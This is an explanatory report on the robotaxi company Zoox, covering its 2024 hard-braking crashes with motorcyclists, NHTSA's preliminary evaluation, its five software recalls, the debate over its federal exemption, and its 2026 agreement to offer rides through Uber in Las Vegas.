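# Zoox's crash and recall history and its 2026 robotaxi agreement with Uber

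## Zoox, its vehicles and the agreement with Uber

Zoox is an American company that designs, builds and operates driverless taxis. Tim Kentley-Klay and Jesse Levinson founded it in 2014. Amazon bought it in 2020, and it remains a separate subsidiary with headquarters in Foster City, California. In March 2026 Zoox agreed to carry customers of the ride-hailing company Uber, which began matching riders in Las Vegas with Zoox vehicles on 16 November 2026. By then Zoox had been through a federal investigation into sudden braking and had filed five recalls of its driving software.

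Zoox is still small for a taxi operator. When it opened its Las Vegas service to the public in September 2025, it had about 50 purpose-built vehicles across Las Vegas and San Francisco, most of them in Las Vegas, a spokesperson told Fortune (2025). By the time of the Uber agreement six months later, it had passed 1 million autonomous miles and carried more than 300,000 riders, according to the electric-vehicle news site Electrek. It has since started driving in more cities. *Zoox Robotaxi Launches in Santa Monica* (Hall, 2026) reports that the company added Austin and Miami earlier in 2026, and that it also runs a paid public service in Las Vegas and a program for early riders in San Francisco.

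### Two fleets under one name

Zoox runs two kinds of vehicle on public roads. Both use its automated driving system (ADS), the software and hardware that drive a vehicle in place of a human.

One fleet consists of Toyota Highlander SUVs that Zoox has retrofitted with its sensors and computers. They keep their steering wheels and pedals, and a safety driver sits ready to take over. Zoox uses these cars for testing and for learning a new city before it offers rides there. Since spring 2025, the test fleet in Los Angeles has been mapping streets and recording how local people drive. Electrek's *Zoox signs on as the official robotaxi partner of Resorts World* counted seven US cities with a Zoox test fleet after the company added Atlanta, and noted that these were not the purpose-built vehicles.

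Zoox's purpose-built robotaxi seats up to four people in two rows that face each other, an arrangement that Zoox and others call carriage seating. It has no steering wheel, pedals or driver's seat, so nobody on board can steer or brake. It can travel equally well in either direction. Zoox advertises more than 100 safety features that no other car on the road has, but that number doesn't measure how often or how badly the vehicle crashes.

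The distinction matters for the safety record because the crashes that set off the federal investigation in 2024 involved only the Highlanders. Zoox develops its driving software on these test cars, so if a Highlander brakes too hard, the robotaxi may well do the same. But Highlander crashes provide no evidence about the robotaxi's backward-facing seats or its cabin without a driver. The Highlanders also have safety drivers, who may prevent some crashes that the software would have had alone and may occasionally cause one. In its account of the Uber deal, the trade publication TTNews described Zoox as having been "more cautious and careful" about putting a service on public streets. Zoox's long use of cars with people at the wheel was part of that caution.

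### How the United States regulates vehicle safety

US law requires vehicle makers to certify that each vehicle they build meets all applicable Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS). Unlike European authorities, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, does not approve new models before they go on the road. It buys and tests some vehicles afterwards and can act against a maker whose certification turns out to be wrong.

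The FMVSS cover equipment and crash protection, including brakes, mirrors, lamps, seat belts and airbags. Many are written for vehicles with a human driver. For example, the standard for light-vehicle brakes requires a foot control, and the Zoox robotaxi has no pedals. A maker whose vehicle does not comply needs an exemption. Zoox first operated under a demonstration exemption, which also covers testing. Since the summer of 2026 it has had a Part 555 exemption, which allows a limited number of non-compliant vehicles into commercial service. The Highlander needed no exemption because Toyota had certified it as an ordinary car.

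None of these standards tests how a vehicle drives, so a vehicle could meet them all and still brake for no good reason or drift across a lane line. NHTSA therefore learns about bad driving by an ADS mostly after the event, mainly through the Standing General Order, which it issued in 2021 and has since amended. The order requires companies to report certain crashes in which an ADS was in use at the time or in the 30 seconds before. Companies must report serious crashes within days, including those that injure a vulnerable road user (a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or anyone else not enclosed by a vehicle), and can report less serious ones monthly. The reports don't determine fault, so the data can include both a robotaxi that another driver hit while it was stopped at a red light and a robotaxi that ran into somebody.

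If the reports or complaints suggest a pattern, NHTSA's defects office can open a preliminary evaluation, the first formal stage of an investigation. This means the agency sees a possible defect but has not yet decided that there is one. Investigators ask the company for data on the vehicles, similar incidents and any changes it has made. They may then close the case or move it to an engineering analysis, a second, more technical stage. Many evaluations end before the agency decides whether there is a defect because the company files a recall first.

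A manufacturer must file a recall within five working days of determining that its product has a safety-related defect, even if there has been no investigation and no one has been hurt. Federal law defines vehicle safety in terms of protecting the public against "unreasonable risk of accidents" arising from a vehicle's design, construction or performance. Because the definition includes performance, an automated vehicle's pattern of driving can count as a defect even when every part of the car works as its engineers intended.

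### What a software recall is

In a conventional recall, the carmaker writes to owners, who book a repair, and a dealer replaces the defective part free of charge. This can take years, and some defective cars stay on the road indefinitely because their owners never respond.

Zoox owns its fleet and has no dealers or outside owners to notify. When its engineers find a fault in the driving software, they can write a fix, test it and install it on every vehicle, and the company then files the defect report with NHTSA. Often the whole fleet has the new software before the public hears of the recall. The vehicles don't have to be returned, and service may continue without a day's interruption, although a company can choose to suspend operations while it works on a fix. Other operators of driverless fleets recall their software the same way.

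The number of vehicles in a Zoox recall filing is the number that ran the faulty software. It can include Highlanders as well as robotaxis, and few of them may ever have shown the fault. A recall of several hundred vehicles therefore does not mean that several hundred dangerous robotaxis are now in traffic. But a recall is more serious than a routine update. Zoox changes its software all the time without telling NHTSA, and it files a recall when it has concluded that the earlier version posed an unreasonable risk to safety.

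The speed of the remedy also does not show that it works. NHTSA does not test the new software before the company installs it, though it can open another inquiry if the problem returns. Replacing a faulty part, such as an airbag inflator, usually fixes the problem. Driving software is harder to fix because a change that corrects one kind of bad behavior can leave a related kind in place or occasionally cause a new one. This matters when judging the recalls Zoox filed after its first, from May 2025 to July 2026.

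### The agreement with Uber

Zoox and Uber announced their partnership on 11 March 2026. According to their joint release, Zoox robotaxis would become available in the Uber app in Las Vegas "this summer" and in Los Angeles by mid-2027, and Uber customers could be matched with one on eligible trips. Zoox would continue to offer rides in its own app in both cities. Zoox had not previously worked with an outside platform.

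Bloomberg's *Uber Strikes Deal With Amazon’s Zoox to Offer Robotaxi Rides (2)* (2026) and the business site Quartz both described the agreement as multiyear, a word that does not appear in the release. Neither company disclosed how they would share revenue or whether Uber customers would pay for Zoox rides. They probably left the question of fares open because Zoox did not yet have regulatory approval to charge for its Las Vegas rides, which had been free since they opened to the public.

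Reuters' *Amazon’s Zoox to start paid robotaxi rides in Vegas next week* (2026), dated 5 August, reported that NHTSA had allowed commercial deployment days earlier. In September Zoox added its first airport service, between the Strip and Harry Reid International Airport, according to Fox Business' *Zoox launches robotaxi service at Las Vegas airport* (2026). Nevada's Transportation Authority also granted a permit for up to 1,000 robotaxis in Clark County, which contains Las Vegas. The permit covers Uber's partnerships with both Zoox and Motional, a driverless-car subsidiary of Hyundai, so the limit applies to the two fleets combined and is not a forecast of how many vehicles Zoox will run.

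The Uber service in Las Vegas began on 16 November, about eight weeks after the end of the summer in which the companies had promised to launch it. Permission to charge fares had arrived around the start of August, leaving very little time for a summer launch. According to *Uber запустил поездки на роботакси Amazon без руля и педалей* (2026), a report in the Russian business daily Kommersant, the service covers parts of the city including the Strip, downtown and the Arts District, and riders pay nothing extra for a driverless trip. Customers cannot specifically request a Zoox, but Uber's app may assign them one when they request certain ordinary kinds of ride.

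Uber has more than 30 automated-vehicle partners, and for some of the other developers it looks after the vehicles as well as finding passengers. Technopolis News' *Zoox robotaxis join the Uber app in Las Vegas* (2026) reports that Uber will not handle maintenance or other services for Zoox in Las Vegas. Zoox therefore remains responsible for the vehicles and their software, including software recalls. Uber supplies customers, many of whom will never have thought of installing the Zoox app. The agreement did not change how the vehicles drive, but it makes them available to more people, which strengthens the case for examining their record.

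Los Angeles is at a much earlier stage, and Uber riders cannot yet get a Zoox there. The robotaxi started driving in Santa Monica in November 2026. Zoox described this first phase to the local newspaper as small and deliberate, with rides only for its employees and their families and friends. It plans to open a waitlist in 2027, ahead of an early rider program like the one in San Francisco. Nine days earlier, at the Las Vegas launch, Technopolis News had likewise reported that employees and their circle would ride first, with commercial service and rides through Uber to follow in 2027. The March release gave a target of mid-2027 for the Uber rides, but the November reports mention only the year.

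Santa Monica may be a demanding place to start. The city has been in court with Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, over nighttime noise and glare from Waymo's charging lots. Santa Monica's city manager, Oliver Chi, welcomed Zoox's "measured, collaborative approach" and said the city expects high standards from any company that brings new technology to its streets.

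### Timeline

- April 2024: Two motorcyclists run into the back of Zoox test Highlanders that had braked suddenly.
- May 2024: NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation of the braking.
- March 2025: Zoox files its first software recall, over unexpected hard braking.
- Early May 2025: Zoox files a second recall, after a robotaxi crash in Las Vegas in April.
- Late May 2025: Zoox files a third recall, after a robotaxi crash in San Francisco.
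- August 2025: NHTSA grants the robotaxi a demonstration exemption.
- 10 September 2025: Zoox opens free rides to the public in Las Vegas.
- November 2025: Zoox admits its first early riders in San Francisco.
- December 2025: Zoox files a fourth recall, over vehicles crossing lane lines.
- 11 March 2026: Zoox and Uber announce their agreement.
- July 2026: Zoox files a fifth recall.
- Days before 5 August 2026: NHTSA allows commercial deployment of the robotaxi.
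- Week of 10 August 2026: Paid rides in Las Vegas are due to start, on the schedule Zoox announced.
- Early September 2026: Zoox begins serving the Las Vegas airport.
- 16 November 2026: Uber begins offering Zoox rides in Las Vegas.

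## Two readings of Zoox's safety record

Some people see Zoox's crashes and recalls as evidence of a careful company that finds and corrects its own mistakes, while others think the company is still finding out, with passengers on board, what its vehicles cannot handle.

Much of the public argument concerned Zoox's request for a Part 555 exemption. NHTSA invited comments on 11 March 2026, the day Zoox and Uber announced their agreement, and the Federal Register's *Zoox, Inc.– Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026) shows that it received 120. The commenters included a think tank, three business associations, an organization of blind people and a federation of transport unions. These six argued over whether federal rules should accommodate a vehicle without human controls. None of them mentioned a Zoox crash or recall, although the company had already filed four recalls. Arguments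 about how the vehicles have driven come mostly from Zoox's managers and from critics who spoke to reporters.

### The reassuring reading

On this reading, the crashes were few and minor. Zoox reported them, stopped service when it needed to, updated the whole fleet quickly and filed recalls without waiting for NHTSA to order any. The recalls are therefore a sign that the company's system for catching faults works.

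The argument depends heavily on Zoox owning its fleet. In a June 2025 letter to NHTSA, Zoox wrote that direct control would let it "swiftly and completely resolve any safety or operational concerns." "Swiftly" is easier to defend than "completely", because a fast update may still miss part of the fault.

The word "voluntary" also needs some qualification. Zoox filed the July 2026 recall without an order, but filing is compulsory once a company has found a safety defect, and Zoox was under some pressure. According to Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade site that carried a Reuters report, the recall came after a letter in which NHTSA told the whole industry to "immediately focus" on driverless vehicles that got in the way of emergency crews.

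Zoox also published a positive case for its safety in August 2026, as it began charging for rides. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) describes the method. Engineers identify hazards and test for failures in computer simulations, on closed courses and on real roads. They estimate the risks from the hardware, the driving software and fleet operations, and add these risks together. Zoox then compares the total with public US crash and fatality figures, adjusted for the roads and conditions in which its robotaxis operate. It aims to be "significantly safer" than human drivers.

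Waymo's cars drove millions of miles under human supervision before they drove alone. Zoox could not do the same with a vehicle that has no manual controls, so it relied more on simulation and analysis, according to Qi Hommes, its vice president of system design. The Highlanders can test the software in traffic, but not the robotaxi as a whole. Zoox started with a small fleet and checked its predictions against what happened on the road. By August it had 3 million miles, which Hommes considered enough for "quite a high confidence" in the predictions. Chief executive Aicha Evans said she wants to go "as fast as we can, but as slow as necessary" in an interview with the business podcast Masters of Scale (2026), recorded when the robotaxi had just passed 2 million driverless miles.

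As Axios points out, the published framework reflects Zoox's own methods and assumptions, and no independent body has certified the result. Its main value is that it gives outsiders something specific to check. Popa (2026), in *Zoox published its safety maths weeks after a fleet recall*, contrasts Zoox's claim to be safer than human drivers with the recall of all 105 robotaxis. The claim and the recall are compatible, because a fleet can have a dangerous fault that shows up only in rare conditions and still crash less often than human drivers overall. But the recall weakens any claim that Zoox had found the important hazards in advance.

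The R Street Institute (2026), a free-market research group, was among Zoox's supporters in the docket. It argued that rules requiring steering wheels, pedals and mirrors are based on the assumption that a human is driving. In its view, applying them to a vehicle that no human can drive adds nothing to safety and could hold back technology that might prevent some of the 35,000 to 40,000 deaths on American roads each year. It said NHTSA should ask whether a design leads to equal or better safety outcomes. R Street called the exemption process an "effective and responsible middle path" because the applicant has to demonstrate safety and NHTSA keeps its authority to supervise. It added that deployment would produce real-world data that the agency could use to write better standards. However, R Street did not discuss Zoox's crashes and recalls, which are an obvious place to look for evidence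 of safety outcomes.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supported Zoox's exemption petition by arguing that automated vehicles could benefit the country. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comment on Zoox NHTSA Exemption Petition*, cited a Chamber study estimating that their widespread use could prevent about 1.4 million crashes and 12,000 deaths a year. Crenshaw also wrote that they would help people who cannot drive, that the United States risks losing its lead to China, and that refusing the exemption could lead to interference with the driving system. The Chamber asked NHTSA to approve the petition "presuming" that it met the agency's safety requirements. The estimate of lives saved assumes that the vehicles are safe, so it is not evidence that Zoox's are. Petricone and Negatu (2026) made a shorter version of the Chamber's argument for the Consumer Technology Association, whose members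 include companies that develop automated vehicles.

### The worrying reading

Road-safety groups' first complaint is a lack of evidence. Peter Kurdock, general counsel of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, told the Associated Press that there was "no data behind the promises" in Zoox's plan. Funk and O'Neil (2026) report in *A robotaxi with no steering wheel just got the green light* that the group objected that Zoox had not given detailed evidence that its vehicles could operate safely on public roads. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) quotes the group's president, Cathy Chase, on automated vehicles in general: "there's no evidence yet that they're safe."

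Crenshaw, by contrast, found "extensive information and data" in Zoox's application. They probably disagreed because Crenshaw was writing about the vehicle's design, while Kurdock wanted evidence of how it behaves in traffic. NHTSA's decision to grant the exemption does not settle their disagreement. In the ruling, which Axios quotes, the agency noted that there are "no performance requirements" for a system that replaces a human driver, and that it could not demand better driving performance when deciding on an exemption.

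The safety case that Zoox published two weeks later partly answers Kurdock's complaint. But 3 million miles is not much, because fatal crashes are so rare that a fleet of drivers far worse than average would probably cover that distance without one. According to Funk and O'Neil, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, said that most companies don't report how many miles their automated vehicles drive, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate. It also said that these companies report many minor incidents that human drivers would never report. That makes robotaxis look worse than they are, so the flaws in the data don't consistently favor either side.

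Critics can also point to the recalls as evidence that new faults keep surfacing on public roads. The software in the latest recall might not detect heavy smoke, and it had been in use since 23 April 2026, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). Zoox acted after a robotaxi had trouble with smoke near a fire in June. TTNews' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke* reports that nobody was hurt and that the update added the ability to detect smoke. This is uncomfortable for a company that relies so much on simulation, because developers can simulate only the conditions they have thought to include. A defender of Zoox would answer that no developer can think of everything, and that a single harmless incident led Zoox to fix the whole fleet.

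Critics of robotaxis also mention vehicles that drive around stopped school buses, enter construction zones or freeze at busy intersections, all of which Carrier Management lists among the reasons for public concern. These complaints are about the whole industry, so it would be unfair to count them all against Zoox.

Some objections concern the vehicle itself and don't depend on its crash record. In its comment *Zoox Must Adhere to National Roadway Safety Standards* (2026), the Transportation Trades Department, a group of transport unions within the AFL-CIO labor federation, "strongly" cautioned NHTSA against approval. The department represents transit workers who will share the road with Zoox's vehicles. It worried that passengers might have no clear way out after a collision or system failure. It wrote that Zoox had given too little detail about where, and in what weather and traffic, the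 vehicle can drive safely, and that reliance on software and remote connections leaves the vehicle open to attack. It also endorsed comments by the Transport Workers Union, the Service Employees International Union and the transportation division of SMART, whose members include rail and transit workers.

The department was just as concerned about precedent. It quoted NHTSA's guidance that exemptions are not meant to excuse a manufacturer from standards that are merely inconvenient or inconsistent with its preferred design. It argued that if NHTSA approved Zoox, other companies would follow, and the terms of one exemption would become the standard for all. It called this "governing by exemption" and asked the agency to write binding rules instead.

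Zoox had considered emergencies. The docket index with NHTSA's (2026) notice of the grant lists a rescue sheet, an emergency response guide and training material for first responders, all dated January 2026. The department still found the application inadequate, though it did not explain how the lack of a steering wheel would trap anyone. Its complaint about vague operating limits is more specific, and NHTSA can address it by setting limits.

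An older criticism was that deploying the robotaxi was illegal. In November 2024, before Zoox had any exemption, *Is Amazon’s robotaxi company trying to sidestep federal safety laws?* (Hawkins, 2024) quoted Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, who called deployment "a violation of the Safety Act." Zoox had certified the robotaxi itself. In its June 2025 letter, it maintained that it had done so in good faith, while acknowledging that NHTSA read the standards differently. The later exemptions gave Zoox the permission that Brooks thought it lacked. For a critic, the episode still raises doubts about the company's judgment, because Zoox acted on a reading of the rules that the regulator did not share.

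### Deployment under close supervision

A third group would let Zoox carry paying passengers if regulators watch it closely. The American Council of the Blind's *Support for Zoox's petition* (2026) backs commercial deployment "under strict federal safety monitoring." Several of the council's members had tried the vehicle and advised on how it could serve blind riders. The council wrote that a lack of accessible transportation is one of the greatest barriers to work, education and health care for people who cannot drive. Crash reports do not measure the harm of making them wait longer for service.

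A supporter and an opponent of the exemptions both wanted more openness. MEMA (2026), the association of vehicle suppliers, doesn't typically comment on individual exemptions, but it supported these provided the evidence shows that the vehicle is at least as safe as a compliant one. It also asked NHTSA to explain how it judges equal safety in an unconventional design, and to use transparent, objective criteria. The Transportation Trades Department wanted NHTSA to refuse, but listed conditions in case it approved the exemptions, including federal approval before any change to the vehicle's operating limits, and data on malfunctions and every intervention by remote staff. NHTSA did require monthly reports on events such as lane departures and kept the power to suspend operations, according to the law firm Baker Donelson's summary, *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*.

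NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, also takes this position. In his *SAE ATS Keynote*, a speech to engineers on 30 July 2026, he announced the exemption, described the agency's approach as one of balance and called NHTSA "the cop on the beat." He told Reuters that the agency could "pull the exemption" if it saw major safety problems. But he also said in the speech that people naturally ask how to know whether an automated vehicle is a safe driver. NHTSA plans to develop a standard test with industry over the next three years and a first set of competency standards within a year. Meanwhile the public is already riding, and this approach will protect them only if NHTSA spots problems early and acts on them.

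Fox Business' *Zoox CEO says autonomous vehicles need regulation* reports that Evans, the chief executive, also agreed that autonomous vehicles should be regulated on 10 August 2026, the day paid rides began in Las Vegas. Zoox could easily support regulation because it had just received its federal permission. Common rules might even help it compete with Tesla, which Axios thinks is unlikely to seek federal approval for its own vehicle without a steering wheel. Still, Evans's answer means that Zoox and many of its critics agree that rules are needed but differ over how strict they should be and whether deployment should wait for them.

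### Where the readings part

The two readings disagree on five points:

- Whether the hard braking in 2024 was a defect. Zoox recalled the software but objected to that description. If the objection is right, the motorcyclists who ran into the test vehicles bear more of the responsibility.
- Whether the later faults share a cause. A new technology will have some unrelated faults, and fixing them one at a time is reasonable. If they all come from one weakness, each update may have dealt only with its latest symptom.
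- What the crash counts prove, given the low mileage, the uneven reporting and the mixture of robotaxis with Highlanders.
- Whether the cabin protects its passengers. The exemption covers parts of two federal standards on protecting occupants, and MEMA noted that such standards may assume forward-facing seats. Few crashes have put the cabin to the test.
- Whether federal oversight is enough to protect Uber's riders.

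## Was the 2024 hard braking a safety defect?

In April 2024 two motorcyclists ran into the back of Zoox test cars, four days apart. Zoox later acknowledged that its software had braked harder than necessary both times, but it spent months arguing to NHTSA that this was not a safety defect. The evidence favors NHTSA. The software braked for people beside or behind the car, so a rider following it had little reason to expect a sudden stop. Zoox has a fair point that the injuries were slight. It also argued that the situations were rare, but it gave no figures in its public account.

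### The two crashes

Both cars were Toyota Highlanders driving themselves in daylight, each with a safety driver. The first crash happened shortly before 5 p.m. on 24 April in Spring Valley, on the western side of Las Vegas. The Highlander was turning right at low speed when its software "braked unnecessarily hard for an adjacent bicyclist," according to the chronology Zoox later filed with NHTSA. A motorcyclist behind was speeding up, apparently to overtake. The safety driver took control after the car began braking, and the motorcycle then hit the rear bumper on the driver's side. The motorcycle and its rider fell.

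The second crash happened in San Francisco on 28 April, just before 1 p.m. A Highlander waiting in the right-hand lane entered the intersection when the light turned green and began to bear right. A motorcyclist who was lane splitting, or riding between lines of traffic, which California allows, came up quickly behind it and moved from the left side of its lane to the right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard. As in the first crash, the safety driver took over, the motorcycle hit the rear bumper and the rider fell. Zoox did not explain the wrong prediction in its chronology. The software may have predicted that the rider would pass on the right, across the path the car was about to take.

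Zoox's first reports to NHTSA contained less detail. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2024), on a website that tracks robotaxis, reproduces what Zoox filed about Las Vegas under the Standing General Order. Zoox didn't mention a cyclist or hard braking, and wrote only that the car "braked." It described the San Francisco braking just as briefly in another report that Platform Aeronaut reproduces. Zoox may still have been working out what the software had done, although it had already taken steps to "mitigate the cause."

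The reports list the Highlander's speed as 2 mph in Las Vegas and 7 mph in San Francisco. These are probably speeds just before impact, after the cars had slowed. The listed speed is 0 mph for a Zoox car that had braked before another vehicle hit it in February 2024.

Accounts of the injuries differ. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2024), the notice that opened its investigation, recorded minor injuries in each crash. An early Associated Press story, published by Fortune as *Amazon self-driving robotaxi unit Zoox under U.S. investigation* (2024), said both motorcyclists were hurt. A fuller version, published by KSL as *Amazon's self-driving robotaxi unit Zoox under investigation by US*, said a motorcyclist and a Zoox driver were hurt.

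The crash reports support the fuller version. In Las Vegas the motorcyclist reported no injury and rode away, but the safety driver later complained of lower back pain. In San Francisco the motorcyclist appeared to have scraped his hands, but he declined medical attention and left without exchanging details. Nobody called the police to either crash, so the public account of both comes almost entirely from Zoox.

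### What NHTSA looked for

The day after each crash, Zoox reported the collision to NHTSA and introduced an "interim containment action," a temporary measure to limit the risk. It also offered to discuss the crashes, and the two sides talked on 26 April and 1 May. On 10 May NHTSA opened its preliminary evaluation, PE24015. The agency estimated that Zoox had 500 vehicles with the system. Besides the two crashes, it planned to examine similar rear-end collisions and how the cars behaved around vulnerable road users in crosswalks.

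NHTSA sent Zoox its questions on 30 May, in *Information Request ID PE24015-1* (2024). It defined a relevant incident as one in which the ADS slowed the car rapidly in response to a road user whose front edge was not ahead of the car's own, and the car made contact with a road user. Braking for a cyclist riding level with the car's doors or a motorcyclist coming up from behind could qualify, but braking for a pedestrian stepping out in front would not. The car could have braked for one person and been hit by another, as in Las Vegas, where it braked for a cyclist and a motorcyclist hit it.

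The definition covers braking that often does no good. Braking for someone in front usually gives both the car and that person more time, but braking for someone approaching from behind leaves that person less room to slow down or swerve. It can still help in some cases, such as when an overtaking rider is about to cut across the front of the car. But NHTSA considered the risk "particularly acute" for people behind a Zoox who could not reasonably anticipate the stop.

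NHTSA also asked Zoox to count every time from June 2021 through May 2024 that the ADS braked at more than 0.4 g on a public road, including times when no crash followed. A car braking at 0.4 g, or 0.4 times the acceleration due to gravity, loses almost 9 mph each second. Zoox had to break down the count and the cars' mileage by month, by area, and by whether a human supervisor or passengers were on board. Investigators could use these figures to work out how often the cars braked hard per mile and whether that rate was changing.

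For each relevant incident since January 2023, NHTSA requested the peak deceleration, video, and a timeline starting 30 seconds before the crash. It also requested the paths the software had predicted for each road user that influenced its decision to brake, and its confidence in those predictions. The agency asked what warning people inside and outside the car would have had, and whether the car had exterior labels to show other drivers that a computer was driving. Zoox risked a penalty of up to $27,168 a day if it failed to answer fully. It responded on 12 July, the deadline.

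Zoox supplied more material in September and asked NHTSA, in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), to keep all of it confidential indefinitely. Zoox said the material described how its system perceives, predicts and plans, and that competitors could benefit from seeing it. That concern is understandable, but outsiders cannot check Zoox's analysis without the material. NHTSA also did not publish the number of hard-braking events when it closed the case.

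NHTSA closed the investigation on 31 March 2025. Its closing notice, *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), concluded that Zoox's vehicles had contributed to four collisions, twice as many as NHTSA had known about at the start. Each involved a vulnerable road user, and three caused an injury. Zoox had reported three of the four under the Standing General Order, which did not require a report on the fourth.

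The notice does not describe the two additional collisions. However, it lists a third crash report with a lower serial number than the one Zoox filed about a February 2024 crash, so the collision it covers probably happened earlier. If so, the braking problem had contributed to a crash before April.

The closing notice also put the number of vehicles at 258, about half the original estimate of 500. NHTSA did not explain the change. It had asked Zoox for a list of every vehicle the company had operated, and the recall Zoox had filed by then also listed 258. The original estimate was probably a rough guess, and there is no sign that NHTSA examined and cleared the other 242 vehicles.

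### Zoox's case against calling it a defect

Zoox replaced the software long before it agreed to a recall. It updated the Highlanders on 30 July 2024 and the robotaxis, which it was then testing without drivers, on 7 November. The robotaxis therefore relied on temporary measures for 100 days longer than the Highlanders. Zoox called these measures "operational mitigations" in a statement quoted in The Robot Report's *Zoox issues voluntary software recall for 258 vehicles* (2025). It had also given extra training to its safety drivers and its teleguidance staff, who help vehicles remotely.

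Zoox met with NHTSA at least six times between late August 2024 and early March 2025. According to Zoox's chronology, the company maintained throughout that neither issue was a defect or an unreasonable risk to safety, because the harm was minor and the situations were unlikely to arise. It told the agency that neither issue had recurred after 28 April 2024 or ever occurred on a robotaxi.

NHTSA was not persuaded. Zoox's safety committee decided on 6 March 2025 to file a recall, and the company filed it on 13 March. Zoox said it was acting "in light of NHTSA's position and in the interest of promoting transparency," as Shepardson and Sophia (2025) reported for Reuters.

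The recall, numbered 25E019, covered software released before 5 November 2024. It described two situations in which the car might brake too hard:

- The car's traffic light had just turned green, and a cyclist was in or near an adjacent crosswalk.
- A motorcyclist or cyclist was rapidly approaching the car from behind.

NHTSA stated in its letter acknowledging the recall, *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Hard Braking* (2025), that such braking can increase the risk of a crash. But it never formally ruled that the software was defective. It closed the case at the first stage because Zoox had filed the recall and provided data indicating that the incidents had stopped. To force a recall, NHTSA would have had to reach a formal decision, which Zoox could have fought in court. Filing required little of Zoox because the new software was already on every vehicle, so the recall is weak evidence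 that the company had changed its mind.

Zoox's argument about severity fits the two April crashes, which left one person with scraped hands and another with a sore back. But the same mistake could do more harm. A motorcyclist who falls in an intersection may land in front of another vehicle. The first situation in the recall arises when a light has just changed and cars are usually moving slowly, but the second might arise at higher speeds.

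The claim that the situations were unlikely is harder to assess. Cyclists are often near crosswalks in cities when the light changes, and motorcycles often come up quickly between lanes in San Francisco. Zoox may have meant that the software seldom reacted badly to them, or that other road users were seldom close enough behind to hit the car. Either could be true, but Zoox would need to give a rate to support it. The absence of cases on robotaxis is only weak evidence of safety, because Zoox had few robotaxis and carried only its own employees in them.

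Zoox could also argue that braking too hard for a cyclist is better than not braking hard enough. Developers had good reason to worry about braking too little after a driverless car operated by Cruise, then owned by General Motors, seriously injured a pedestrian in 2023. Making software slower to brake in general may cause cars to hit more people in front of them. But NHTSA's investigation was about responses to people alongside and behind the car, and Zoox corrected those within a few months by updating its software, which makes the risk hard to call reasonable.

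### Was the rider behind at fault?

People usually assume that a driver who hits the car in front was following too closely. The Truth About Cars' *NHTSA Launches Investigation Into Amazon’s Self-Driving Zoox Division* applied similar reasoning to the motorcyclists. It argued that new riders, and experienced riders on an unfamiliar motorcycle, often cannot brake as hard as the machine allows, so they need more distance to stop, and that they should always leave themselves a way out.

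This argument has some merit. The Las Vegas rider was accelerating toward a car that was turning, and the San Francisco rider came up fast and changed sides behind the Highlander. Motorcyclists also hit automated cars that have done nothing unusual. In May 2024, a lane-splitting rider hit a Waymo stopped in San Francisco traffic, according to a report on Platform Aeronaut.

A more serious crash happened in Spring Valley that August. According to a Zoox report reproduced by Platform Aeronaut, a motorcyclist riding at high speed clipped an SUV, fell, and slid into a Zoox Highlander that was slowing gradually for a red light. The motorcycle trapped the rider's leg, and an ambulance later took the rider away. If Zoox's description is accurate, the Highlander's braking was not to blame.

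But the distance a rider needs depends heavily on how hard the car in front brakes. In an illustrative example, which does not reconstruct either April crash, a motorcycle follows a car, both traveling at 30 mph (13.4 meters per second). The rider takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 0.5 g.

If the car brakes gently, at 0.2 g, the gap shrinks by 2.2 meters during the rider's reaction time. The rider then brakes harder than the car and matches its speed a second later, while the gap shrinks by another 1.5 meters. A starting gap of about 3.7 meters, less than the length of a Highlander, is enough to avoid a collision.

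If the car brakes at 0.7 g, it stops in 13.1 meters. The motorcycle travels 20.1 meters before the rider starts braking and 18.3 meters while braking, for a total of 38.4 meters. The rider needs a gap of about 25 meters to avoid a collision, almost seven times as much as before. The table also includes a stop at 0.4 g, the level above which NHTSA asked Zoox to count braking events.

| How hard the car brakes | Gap the rider needs | The same gap in seconds at 30 mph |
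|---|---|---|
| 0.2 g | 3.7 m | 0.3 |
| 0.4 g | 15.5 m | 1.2 |
| 0.7 g | 25.3 m | 1.9 |

Better braking skills would help the rider, but keeping farther back would help more. Even if the rider could brake as hard as the car, at 0.7 g, the necessary gap would be about 20 meters, because the motorcycle covers that distance before the rider reacts. The two-second gap that driving instructors often recommend is 26.8 meters at this speed, just enough for the hardest stop in the table. A rider following one second behind would be safe if the car braked gently but would hit it if it braked at 0.4 g or more.

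So a rider who follows too closely shares responsibility. The example also shows the danger of unnecessary hard braking: a gap that is adequate for most stops becomes far too short. NHTSA asked for the peak deceleration in the actual crashes but did not publish it in the closing notice, so Zoox's cars may have braked more or less sharply than 0.7 g.

Hard braking also matters in the April crashes, which happened at lower speeds with the motorcycles gaining on the cars. A car moving at a steady 10 mph covers 6.7 meters in 1.5 seconds, but if it brakes at 0.7 g it stops in about 1.5 meters. A rider who expects the car to keep moving therefore has about 5 meters less road than expected by the time they can react.

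Drivers and riders judge when to expect a stop partly by looking past the car in front, at the traffic lights and other vehicles. In San Francisco, the light had just turned green and the car braked because of the rider, so he could hardly have expected it. In Las Vegas, the cyclist might have given the rider some warning, but Zoox called the amount of braking unnecessary.

A crash can involve both a careless rider and a defective car. The federal definition of vehicle safety concerns an unreasonable risk of accidents, and some carelessness by other people on the road is predictable. NHTSA found only that Zoox's vehicles had "contributed to" the collisions, which doesn't rule out that the riders contributed too.

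### Did the hard braking stop?

NHTSA accepted Zoox's data showing that the update had resolved the problem. In June 2025, in one of two superficially similar crashes in San Francisco, an e-scooter rider came up fast on the right of a Highlander, then swerved left to overtake and hit the rear of the car. According to the report on Platform Aeronaut, the car had been slowing gradually for a turn with its signal on, and the safety driver completed the stop. Nobody reported an injury. Gradual slowing is what the corrected software should produce, but because the safety driver intervened, it is impossible to know what the software would have done next.

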